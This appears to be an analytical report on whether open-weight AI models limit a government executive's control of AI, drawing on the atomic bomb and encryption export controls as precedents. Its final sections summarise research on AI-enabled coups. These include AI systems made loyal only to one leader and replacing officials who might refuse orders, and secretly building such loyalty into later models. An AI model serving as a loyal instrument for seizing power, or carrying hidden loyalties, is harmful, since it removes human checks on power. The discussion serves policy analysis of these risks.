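# Open-weight AI models as a limit on executive control of AI

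## Open-weight models and the kinds of control an executive might want

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies. Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic with its Claude models, keep the weights on computers they control and sell or grant access to the models.

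If anyone can get a copy of a capable model, a president or party leadership will probably struggle to keep AI to itself, as the United States tried to do with the atomic bomb after 1945. "The executive" here means the head of government or ruling leadership, together with the ministries, agencies and forces under it. How far open weights limit an executive depends a good deal on what it wants from AI, because releasing a model's weights can prevent one kind of control while making another easier.

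### What a developer publishes

A language model is a large network of simple calculating units. Training sets the strength of each connection between them, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with human feedback, or with mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

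Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. Both training and inference use compute, meaning chips and the time they run. Newer "reasoning" models use more compute at inference because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop it from refusing requests.

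All this spending produces a file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model is much harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. Much of the disagreement about open weights and power is over whether the ease of copying a model matters more than the difficulty of running it.

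Developers vary in how much access they give to their models. Some keep a model internal. Others offer it through an app, or through an interface that lets customers' programs send it requests and sometimes fine-tune it. Others let people download the weights, and some of these also release the training code and data. The important distinction for control is between access through an interface and a download. A developer that hosts its model can monitor customers, refuse them or cut them off, but it cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

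People often call downloadable models "open source", which overstates what users can do with them. Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can rebuild it and develop it in a new direction. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can adjust the model but cannot retrain it or change its basic design, and that they depend on the original developer for any large improvement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

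That dependence looks weaker now than it did in 2024, at least for organisations with many chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as a version of Kimi K3 post-trained with substantially more compute. K3's weights had been public since July, so an outsider with comparable chips and training tasks could, in principle, have attempted something similar.

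Licences can restrict openness further. Forkast, a business news site, reports that Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-max requires AI businesses whose revenue passes a $50 million threshold to negotiate a commercial agreement. Such terms matter to companies that a court can reach, but probably very little to a foreign army. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) judge in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often have limited means of enforcing them.

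### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back. Websites such as Hugging Face, the main library of open-weight models, can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual users. But people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies and can post them elsewhere. The developer cannot force a correction on those copies. As Tse and colleagues note, it also cannot monitor who runs the model or trace misuse back to a source.

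TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5, 2026 that the weights of the newest Kimi model were on Hugging Face. From then on, an order from Beijing to Moonshot, or from Washington to Hugging Face, could have stopped the official downloads and discouraged new users, but it could not have retrieved the copies already made. A government therefore has the most power over open weights before they are published.

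### The main developers

Four Chinese developers account for much of the evidence on open-weight models.

- DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou whose R1 model led to a record one-day fall in the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts. Until 2026 it lived on money from its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026).
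- Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also called Zhipu, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It wrote the risk framework cited above together with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models, which outside developers have adapted into more variants than Google's and Meta's models combined, by a March 2026 count that Xinhua cites.

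### Three kinds of control

To say that an executive "monopolizes" AI can mean several things, and open weights affect them differently.

Exclusive possession is a kind of control in which only the executive and those it chooses have a capability. The United States had this with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A president would have it with AI if only the president's agencies and chosen contractors could run models above a certain level of capability.

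Denial is an executive's power to stop others from getting, using or keeping a capability. Nuclear powers use it when they restrict trade in the fissile material needed for a bomb, even though none of them is the only country with the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar approach for AI, with export controls on advanced chips and tight security around weights.

An executive has command of use when it can use AI as it wishes and no company, official or court can refuse. A US president can order a nuclear strike without asking the companies that built the missiles. A vendor's rules may forbid what a defence ministry wants to do with a rented closed model, but the vendor cannot stop a ministry that runs downloaded weights on its own computers.

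*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats that last possibility as a reason for governments to prefer open weights. It recommends models that no vendor can withdraw and that an agency can fine-tune on classified data, using machines cut off from outside networks. This removes only the company's veto, since officials can still disobey and courts can still forbid a use. Downloadable weights end an executive's exclusive possession of a model, but they can also give that executive, and every other, more control over their own use of it.

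### The diffusion argument

The idea that open weights spread power has supporters with quite different interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists decentralised power among the benefits of open-weight models, and warns that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers keep them closed. Tse and colleagues also list "diffusion of power" as a benefit. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, speaks for an executive whose own power open-weight models might limit. It accuses Western developers of creating an oligopoly in which a few companies and nations monopolize AI.

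In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The weights of capable models are public.
2. Foreign developers publish such weights beyond the reach of any one government.
3. Followers soon match the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not.
4. Therefore no executive can monopolize AI.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute at the end of 2026. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model scored 55 on the independent Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Developers' technical reports and data on use both test this premise. Use matters because weights that hardly anyone can run are public in little more than name. It is large by official count, with *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's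 Daily, 2026) giving a figure from China's industry ministry of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on which government is trying to exert control. Beijing can presumably order a company in Hangzhou to keep its weights secret, but Washington cannot. Beijing also has a financial stake in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (Liu, 2026) cites media reports that state capital made up 27% of the company's second funding round, although Liang kept control. Because the main open-weight developers are all in China, open-weight models protect better against an American monopoly than against a Chinese one. Protection against Beijing would have to come from copies already abroad and from developers elsewhere, such as the Swiss public consortium that, according to Mozilla, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

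One test of premise 3 is the lag between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from a few months to just under a year. Technical reports are also relevant because they show how developers who are behind catch up and what it costs them. One method is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Testers can compare only the models they can access, so an executive with private access to an unreleased model could have a longer lead than public rankings show. The premise also depends on a steady supply of new open-weight releases, because old weights stay available permanently but fall further behind with each new closed model.

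If all three premises hold, exclusive possession of any given capability is temporary, and how much that limits an executive depends on what it could do in the months before others caught up. The premises would not show that denial is impossible. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once the weights are out. This contrast holds for the model files, but much less for the hardware needed to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws the opposite lesson from the same comparison, because few companies can make the chips that run frontier models and most AI compute sits in large data centres. An executive that cannot stop a download may still be able to stop the sale of chips. Nothing in the premises counts against command of use.

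So the step from the premises to the conclusion needs its own evidence. Historical cases show what happened to executives who lost a monopoly over an earlier technology. Theory can specify when the spread of a capability limits whoever had it first. Case reports show who has used open models and whether that use restrained a government or helped one.

### The rival claim

Critics can accept that weights spread and still argue that power merely moves to other holders, chiefly other governments, cloud companies and the owners of chips. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that limited access to compute keeps influence with a small set of actors even when models are open. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to a United Nations scientific panel's preliminary report, as covered in The Next Web's *UN’s first global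 AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026).

The way open models reach their users fits this view fairly well. US export controls leave Chinese developers short of chips, and publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve the model for them. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, an analyst named Chan expects large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3, and says open weights are a way to "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have built. A small firm that uses Kimi through such a platform doesn't depend on Moonshot or the closed developers. It depends on the host instead, but it can usually switch hosts, which a customer of a closed model may not be able to do.

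The diffusion argument and the rival claim can both be true, since an executive may lose any chance of a monopoly without ordinary people or small states gaining much power. They conflict over whether an executive can deny people access to models. If many organisations can run capable models on their own machines, the executive has to find and stop each of them. But if most users reach open models through a few companies' data centres, it can order those companies to cut them off, and the fact that nobody can recall the weights will not help the users much.

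## Two historical cases: the atomic bomb and encryption

The United States has twice tried to keep a technology under government control while people elsewhere were learning to make it. After 1945 it tried to remain the only country with the atomic bomb. From the 1970s until 2000 it tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone without the right key. The bomb is the usual comparison for a government monopoly on AI, but encryption software is more like model weights in that anyone who had it could copy it for almost nothing.

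Both attempts failed on their own terms. Even so, the executive came out of each with more power than that failure would suggest.

### How the United States tried to keep the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, included American, British and Canadian scientists. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the American and British governments promised not to use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent, so in principle a British prime minister could veto an American atomic attack. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) records that the two governments cancelled their atomic agreements in January 1948, with a few exceptions, none of which kept the veto.

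Congress had already ended most of the sharing. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and its secrecy rules also covered weapons. This caused a rift with Britain, which had contributed technology and manpower, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

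At home, the Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Act gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material under US jurisdiction, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, even if a private company had made it. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers could borrow amounts too small for a weapon, and the Commission had to recall the material from anyone who misused it.

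The Act also controlled knowledge. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the Commission cleared for publication. The definition applied no matter who produced the data, so a physicist working alone could, in theory, write something that was secret from the start. Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could face up to twenty years in prison or, if a jury recommended it, life imprisonment or death.

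Abroad, the United States relied mainly on buying up uranium. In 1944 it and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to acquire mineral rights around the world. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through the personal bank account of its director, General Leslie Groves, partly to avoid oversight by Congress. In a secret letter in December 1945, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium, but only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop over ten years or more regardless of cost. He thought that complete control was impossible, and that Russia could probably not use its own poor ores unless it ignored production costs altogether.

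The United States also offered to give up its atomic monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department, with a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, proposed that an international authority own the facilities and materials needed for atomic weapons. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June and added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The United States refused to give up its bombs until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without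 outside control. The plan had failed by early 1947.

### Why the monopoly ended after four years

American officials disagreed widely about how long their lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Houghton (2014) notes in *(W)Archives* that President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

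Groves knew more about the project than anyone, but his forecasts of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb were among the worst. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* lists three from the autumn of 1945. In September he told the War Department that the Soviets would need about eight years with a major effort, or up to ten at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy, they would need 15 to 20 years, and "more likely the latter". Physicists with less access to secrets did better. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that it would take five years.

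Part of the reason is that Groves had asked the American industrialists who had just built the plants how hard the work would be, and they had a low opinion of Soviet labour and machinery. An official of the chemical company DuPont told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like the one at Hanford, which made plutonium. In 1948 Groves wrote in a magazine that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints in 1945. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, meaning that Groves assumed the Soviets would have to do everything the American way.

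The CIA made a similar mistake about uranium. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's estimates from October 1946, when analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. With further analysis, the forecast became narrower and less accurate. Analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which showed little usable ore in the Soviet Union, over evidence from their own sources. An engineer at a chemical complex in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium was for extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviets could not have enough ore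 for a project of that size.

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Routine American detection flights had begun only that spring. Five days after the test, an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters, and Truman announced the test on September 23. Burr (2009), who edited declassified documents on the episode, notes that three days before the announcement a CIA office was still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

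Spying helped the Soviets, but it does not explain most of their success. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Burr estimates that spying on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Even with the design, they needed reactors, uranium and several years of industrial work. Stealing a model's weights would save a rival much more, since the weights are the finished product and the thief needs only the machines to run them.

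Groves correctly predicted that a uranium shortage and a ruined economy would slow the Soviet bomb project, but controlling the supply of uranium did not delay it by the decade or more he expected. Gordin attributes this mainly to Stalin, who was willing to sacrifice almost anything for a bomb. Stalin could divert resources from civilians to the project, search Central Asia for ore and strip factories from occupied Europe. It is uncertain how far the comparison applies to chips, because chips are much harder to make than uranium is to mine.

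Groves and the industrialists had seen how hard the bomb was to build the first time, which seems to have made them overestimate how hard it would be the second time. A government with private access to an unreleased AI model could make the same error and plan for a longer monopoly than it has.

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but this monopoly did not let Truman dictate terms to the Soviet Union. During that time, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, backed a Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. American officials did think the bomb was holding Soviet power in check in Western Europe. They may have been right, but nobody can know what Stalin would have done without it.

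The law adjusted slowly. In October 1951 Congress amended the Act through *Public Law 235* to let the government share some restricted data with other nations. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 went further, letting private companies build and run reactors under licence and setting out when the government could share data with other countries. But it kept the category of restricted data, and the text in the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* still bars exchanges outside those exceptions. Congress had stopped trying to keep atomic energy as a national monopoly, but it was still trying to deny weapons to most of the world. Denial has worked better than the monopoly did. Eight decades after the first test, nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have built one.

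### The president's control of the arsenal

The president's authority over American bombs grew firmer as the American monopoly was ending. Truman had ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after the attack on Nagasaki. The 1946 Act then left the bombs with the civilian Commission but let the president direct it to deliver them to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary" for national defence. The Commission also needed his consent, at least once a year, to make bombs.

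In a history of Truman and the bomb, Wellerstein (2025) describes a White House meeting on July 21, 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade. Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the whole atomic stockpile. He argued that divided control could cause confusion or delay in a surprise attack and that soldiers needed to know the weapons they would use. Truman replied that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request.

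The custody decision left open who could order an attack. That spring, the Army secretary, Kenneth Royall, had pointed out that the government had no official answer and suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might decide. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, adopted in September 1948 and known as NSC-30, left the decision to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required". This policy, which now allows one person to start a nuclear war, began partly as a way to keep that power from generals. NSC-30 also advised against deciding in advance whether to use the bomb, partly because any sign of doubt might encourage a Soviet attack.

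Truman transferred custody of nuclear weapons to the military in stages but kept the decision to use them. In 1950, after the Korean War began, he allowed the military to take non-nuclear parts of some bombs overseas. In April 1951 he gave the military a small number of complete weapons to station on Guam without first consulting the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, according to the Nuclear Secrecy blog. By September 1952 he had agreed that the Defense Department would hold all bombs kept abroad and any it needed at home. These transfers removed much of the Commission's role as a check without reducing the president's authority. The arsenal grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, according to declassified figures.

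The Soviet bomb seems to have strengthened the case for leaving the decision to use atomic weapons with one person. In a 1952 study, the National Security Council expected Congress to declare war before any atomic attack if there was time. But it also reasoned that atomic weapons suited surprise attacks, that the United States would then have to strike back at once, and that the president would do so under his own constitutional powers. It advised consulting leaders of Congress first, "time permitting". This argument from speed would have been weak while only the United States had the bomb. It can't explain the origin of the policy, though, which dates from NSC-30, a year before the Soviet test.

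The legal basis for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch is somewhat unclear. Truman said in November 1950 that, by law, only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the power mainly to policy tradition, while the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) treats it as part of the president's role as commander in chief. In practice, the president can seek advice but doesn't need the agreement of Congress or military advisers.

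Garry Wills argues in his 2010 book *Bomb Power* that the president's sole control of the bomb changed the presidency, and that the secrecy and permanent emergency around the bomb spread into covert operations, undeclared wars and, eventually, torture. Powers (2010), a sympathetic reviewer, thinks this argument is new and important. On this account, Congress gives way in a crisis because the bomb is too dangerous to interfere with and the president might know something that Congress does not.

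Other reviewers found the argument too simple. Coffey (2011) calls it a fallacy to infer that the bomb caused what came after it, and attributes the strong presidency to the Civil War, two world wars and the Depression. Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, notes that the Pentagon was finished in 1943, before the first atomic bomb test, and traces the national security state to the broad idea of American security that policymakers adopted in the early 1940s. The London Review of Books' review of *Bomb Power* adds that postwar presidents often took aggressive positions because they feared Congress and the voters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the presidency had escaped the control of both. It also notes that the authority to launch nuclear weapons has been of little use to presidents, starting with Truman in Korea.

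These objections seem strong against the claim that the bomb explains the modern presidency, but they do not refute the narrower point. Between 1945 and 1952, the president went from sharing a veto with Britain to having sole authority over a growing arsenal. The United States lost exclusive possession of the bomb in the middle of that period, but this did not reverse the president's growing command of its use.

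The end of the American monopoly gave the bomb to Stalin and later to the leaders of a few other states, but it gave no power to ordinary people in the Soviet Union or anywhere else. Those leaders could deter an American president, which limits what a president can do abroad but does little to limit what a president can do at home.

### Encryption: trying to control what anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits. An attacker with no better method must try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which computers of the mid-1990s could search in days. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38, far too many to search.

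For most of the twentieth century, governments did most of the advanced work on codes. In the United States, that work fell chiefly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. This changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. British government mathematicians had found closely related methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but outsiders still found the same ideas with pencil and paper.

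The US government's main tool was export control. The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so a company needed a licence to sell a strong product abroad. Americans could use any encryption at home, but many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker export version to Americans too. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, maintained two versions, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using about 120 idle computers.

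The best-known failure of control began in June 1991, when Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt email. Zimmermann was worried about a Senate bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could read messages. Friends posted the program online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported munitions, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. A prosecution might have frightened other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies already in circulation.

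The export rules also treated printed code differently from the same code on disk. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the version that programmers write and read, as a book, which the rules did not cover. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed copies of a later version and rebuilt the program from them, without anyone exporting a file.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device that encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. The administration wanted people to have strong encryption while the executive kept a way to read it. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that users could defeat the scheme. Each transmission carried a block of data that let investigators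 identify the key, but only a 16-bit checksum protected it. A user could generate fake blocks until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Weak demand was probably a bigger problem, since the scheme was voluntary and few customers wanted a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

Two lawsuits challenged the export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but the State Department said he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 in May 1999 that source code of this kind was expression, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The panel found the licensing system unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants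 no prompt review by a court. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protected source code, but added that courts should consider what the code could do when weighing the government's interests.

The record does not clearly show that the courts forced the government to give up its controls on encryption. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit ruled after the government had changed its rules. Neither decision dealt with model weights, whose status as protected speech is a separate question.

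Commercial pressure was probably at least as important. Researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999. American companies could argue that the export rules no longer kept encryption from foreigners and only sent sales to competitors abroad. New rules in January 2000 let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a one-time government review. People could also publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

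The NSA had other ways to get at messages despite this apparent defeat. In September 2013 the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme costing about $250 million a year, whose activities included secretly influencing the design of commercial products to make them easier to break. The reports drew attention to a random-number generator in a US government standard, which cryptographers had suspected since 2007 of containing a back door. Anyone who knew certain secret values could predict the generator's output and so work out the encryption keys. A month later the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, much of which the companies had not encrypted.

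The mathematics of encryption had largely held up. Snowden said in 2013 that strong encryption still worked if people implemented it properly. The NSA had instead exploited the places where messages were readable, often inside a few large companies. People who rent access to open models from a cloud provider face a similar weakness, even though the models are public.

Encryption also took a long time to reach ordinary users. Strong encryption was available to nearly everyone for most of the 25 years after PGP's release in 1991, but it protected few people's private messages. In a 1999 study by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only four of twelve participants could correctly sign and encrypt an email with PGP in 90 minutes. Mass use came much later, when companies built encryption into products people already used. WhatsApp turned it on by default for about a billion users in 2016.

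### How the bomb, encryption and model weights compare

The atomic bomb and encryption differ in almost every feature that affects how easily a government can control a technology, and AI model weights share some features with each.

| | Atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Strong encryption, 1990s | Open model weights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | More fissile material and another weapon | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, apart from storage |
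| Scarce inputs | Uranium, reactors and enrichment plants | Skilled programmers | Advanced chips, for training and for running the largest models |
| Visibility | Large plants, and tests that leave debris | Hard to tell who has the software | Large data centres are visible, private copies mostly are not |
| Independent makers | One government, then two | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries | A few leading developers, mostly in China |

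Trying to stop people from copying published weights looks much like trying to stop the spread of PGP. Making a frontier model is closer to making an atomic bomb, since it takes a large and expensive site that a foreign government could probably see. Running a model falls somewhere in between, because a small one works on an ordinary computer but the largest need many chips. A government therefore has more ways to control AI than it had to control encryption.

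Two cases can't show how likely any of this is. They are famous partly because the attempts at control failed, and successful attempts get less attention. Both also come from the United States, where a student could sue the State Department and companies could lobby Congress, so they are little guide to what Beijing could do to a company in Hangzhou. They are more useful as counterexamples. The bomb shows that an executive can lose a monopoly without losing command of the technology, and encryption shows that even a powerful government can't always contain software by calling it a weapon.

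The technologies also differ in how closely people must keep up with a government to use them against it. A nuclear state can deter a much stronger one with relatively few bombs. A good cipher protects a message however much better the other side's ciphers are, and it can do so for decades without improvement. The US government adopted its current standard cipher in 2001, and people still use it every day. A model that helps someone check an official's figures or find flaws in their own software may also stay useful for years. But when people need AI to compete with an executive's AI, for instance to defend a network against it, their model's usefulness depends on how far behind it is. People who rely on open models for this need new releases, which only a few companies can provide, whereas PGP's users could keep their messages private without a steady supply of new ciphers.

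## Theory: when the spread of AI would limit an executive and when it would not

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. His examples were tanks and bombers, which favour the state, and muskets, which people could produce almost anywhere and which helped the American and French revolutions to succeed. He added that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" only while nobody has an answer to it.

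Eighty years later Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, asked whether language models are more like tanks or muskets. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the money, data and expertise to build one. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) saw reasons to hope that the technology would be closer to a musket. More developers could build models, open models might soon compete with the best, and smaller ones could do useful work on a personal computer. He suggests watching whether training stays as costly as the Manhattan Project, whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware, and whether open research stays healthy. He also warns that design can override a technology's natural tendency. Photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents spread forbidden texts,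 but a manufacturer can make each machine leave a mark that identifies it.

Open-weight models don't fit Orwell's rule neatly, because the best ones are very hard to make but cheap to copy. Scores of countries could make rifles, so no single supplier could disarm a rebellion, but users of open models depend on a few developers for new ones.

### How opponents could check an executive

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They argue that if everyone had such AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. They worry about exclusive access, where a few company executives or officials have far stronger capabilities than everyone else.

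The argument is clearest for an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on their power one at a time, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Davidson gives Venezuela as the best example in Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Such a coup usually involves a long struggle with courts, legislators and rival politicians. A leader who has powerful AI and can deny it to these opponents gains an advantage at every stage. If the opponents have comparable AI, their lawyers can look for weaknesses in a decree as quickly as the government's lawyers can draft it, and their engineers can look for flaws in their own networks before the government's hackers find them.

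Opponents also need to act together, and open models may not help much with that. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed when soldiers believe the others will go along. A tenth of an army can win even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others feel the same way. This is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Open models could give every opponent good advice, but each might still be afraid to move first.

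*AI-Enabled Coups* describes a second danger that depends little on who else has AI. Even dictators need soldiers, police and civil servants, who sometimes refuse orders. If a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader, this check would disappear. Open weights may make such a replacement easier. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone, but a ministry can avoid them by running downloaded weights.

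The report proposes sharing strategic capabilities widely and giving hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It stops short of recommending that everything be published, although it accepts that this would do the most to prevent exclusive access. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, which would otherwise stay restricted. Employees and outside auditors would have access to AI that can do AI research, so that nobody could secretly build loyalty to one person into later models. This arrangement would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, which open weights cannot do. But a determined president might cancel it, whereas no president could recall open weights that people had already downloaded. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power.

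### Why the best capabilities may stay in few hands

The mutual check works only if opponents can get good enough AI, and Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they will. When they wrote, the cost of developing a frontier model was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. High initial costs and low costs for each extra customer are typical of a natural monopoly. The first developer to automate AI research might also pull far ahead of the rest.

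Governments could reduce the number of developers further. A US congressional commission had already called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and the report estimates that merging the leading developers into one national project could give that project a lead of many years. The leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their work.

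Access could also narrow within a single developer. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had still not released it when the report came out in April 2025. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to restrict them even among its own staff, but its chief executive could demand an exemption, and so could a head of state who cites national security. Automated research would make it easier to restrict access, because a company would no longer need to give hundreds of researchers its best model. Anthropic imposed a less severe restriction in 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos from general release. Many people could still use the model, but only for defensive security work at companies Anthropic selected, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase.

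The report also lists reasons to expect more developers. In one dataset, only four groups developed the most expensive models of 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that a developer could approach the frontier with relatively little compute. Thieves may steal weights, and rising profits may attract more companies. Davidson and his co-authors find these reasons weaker overall.

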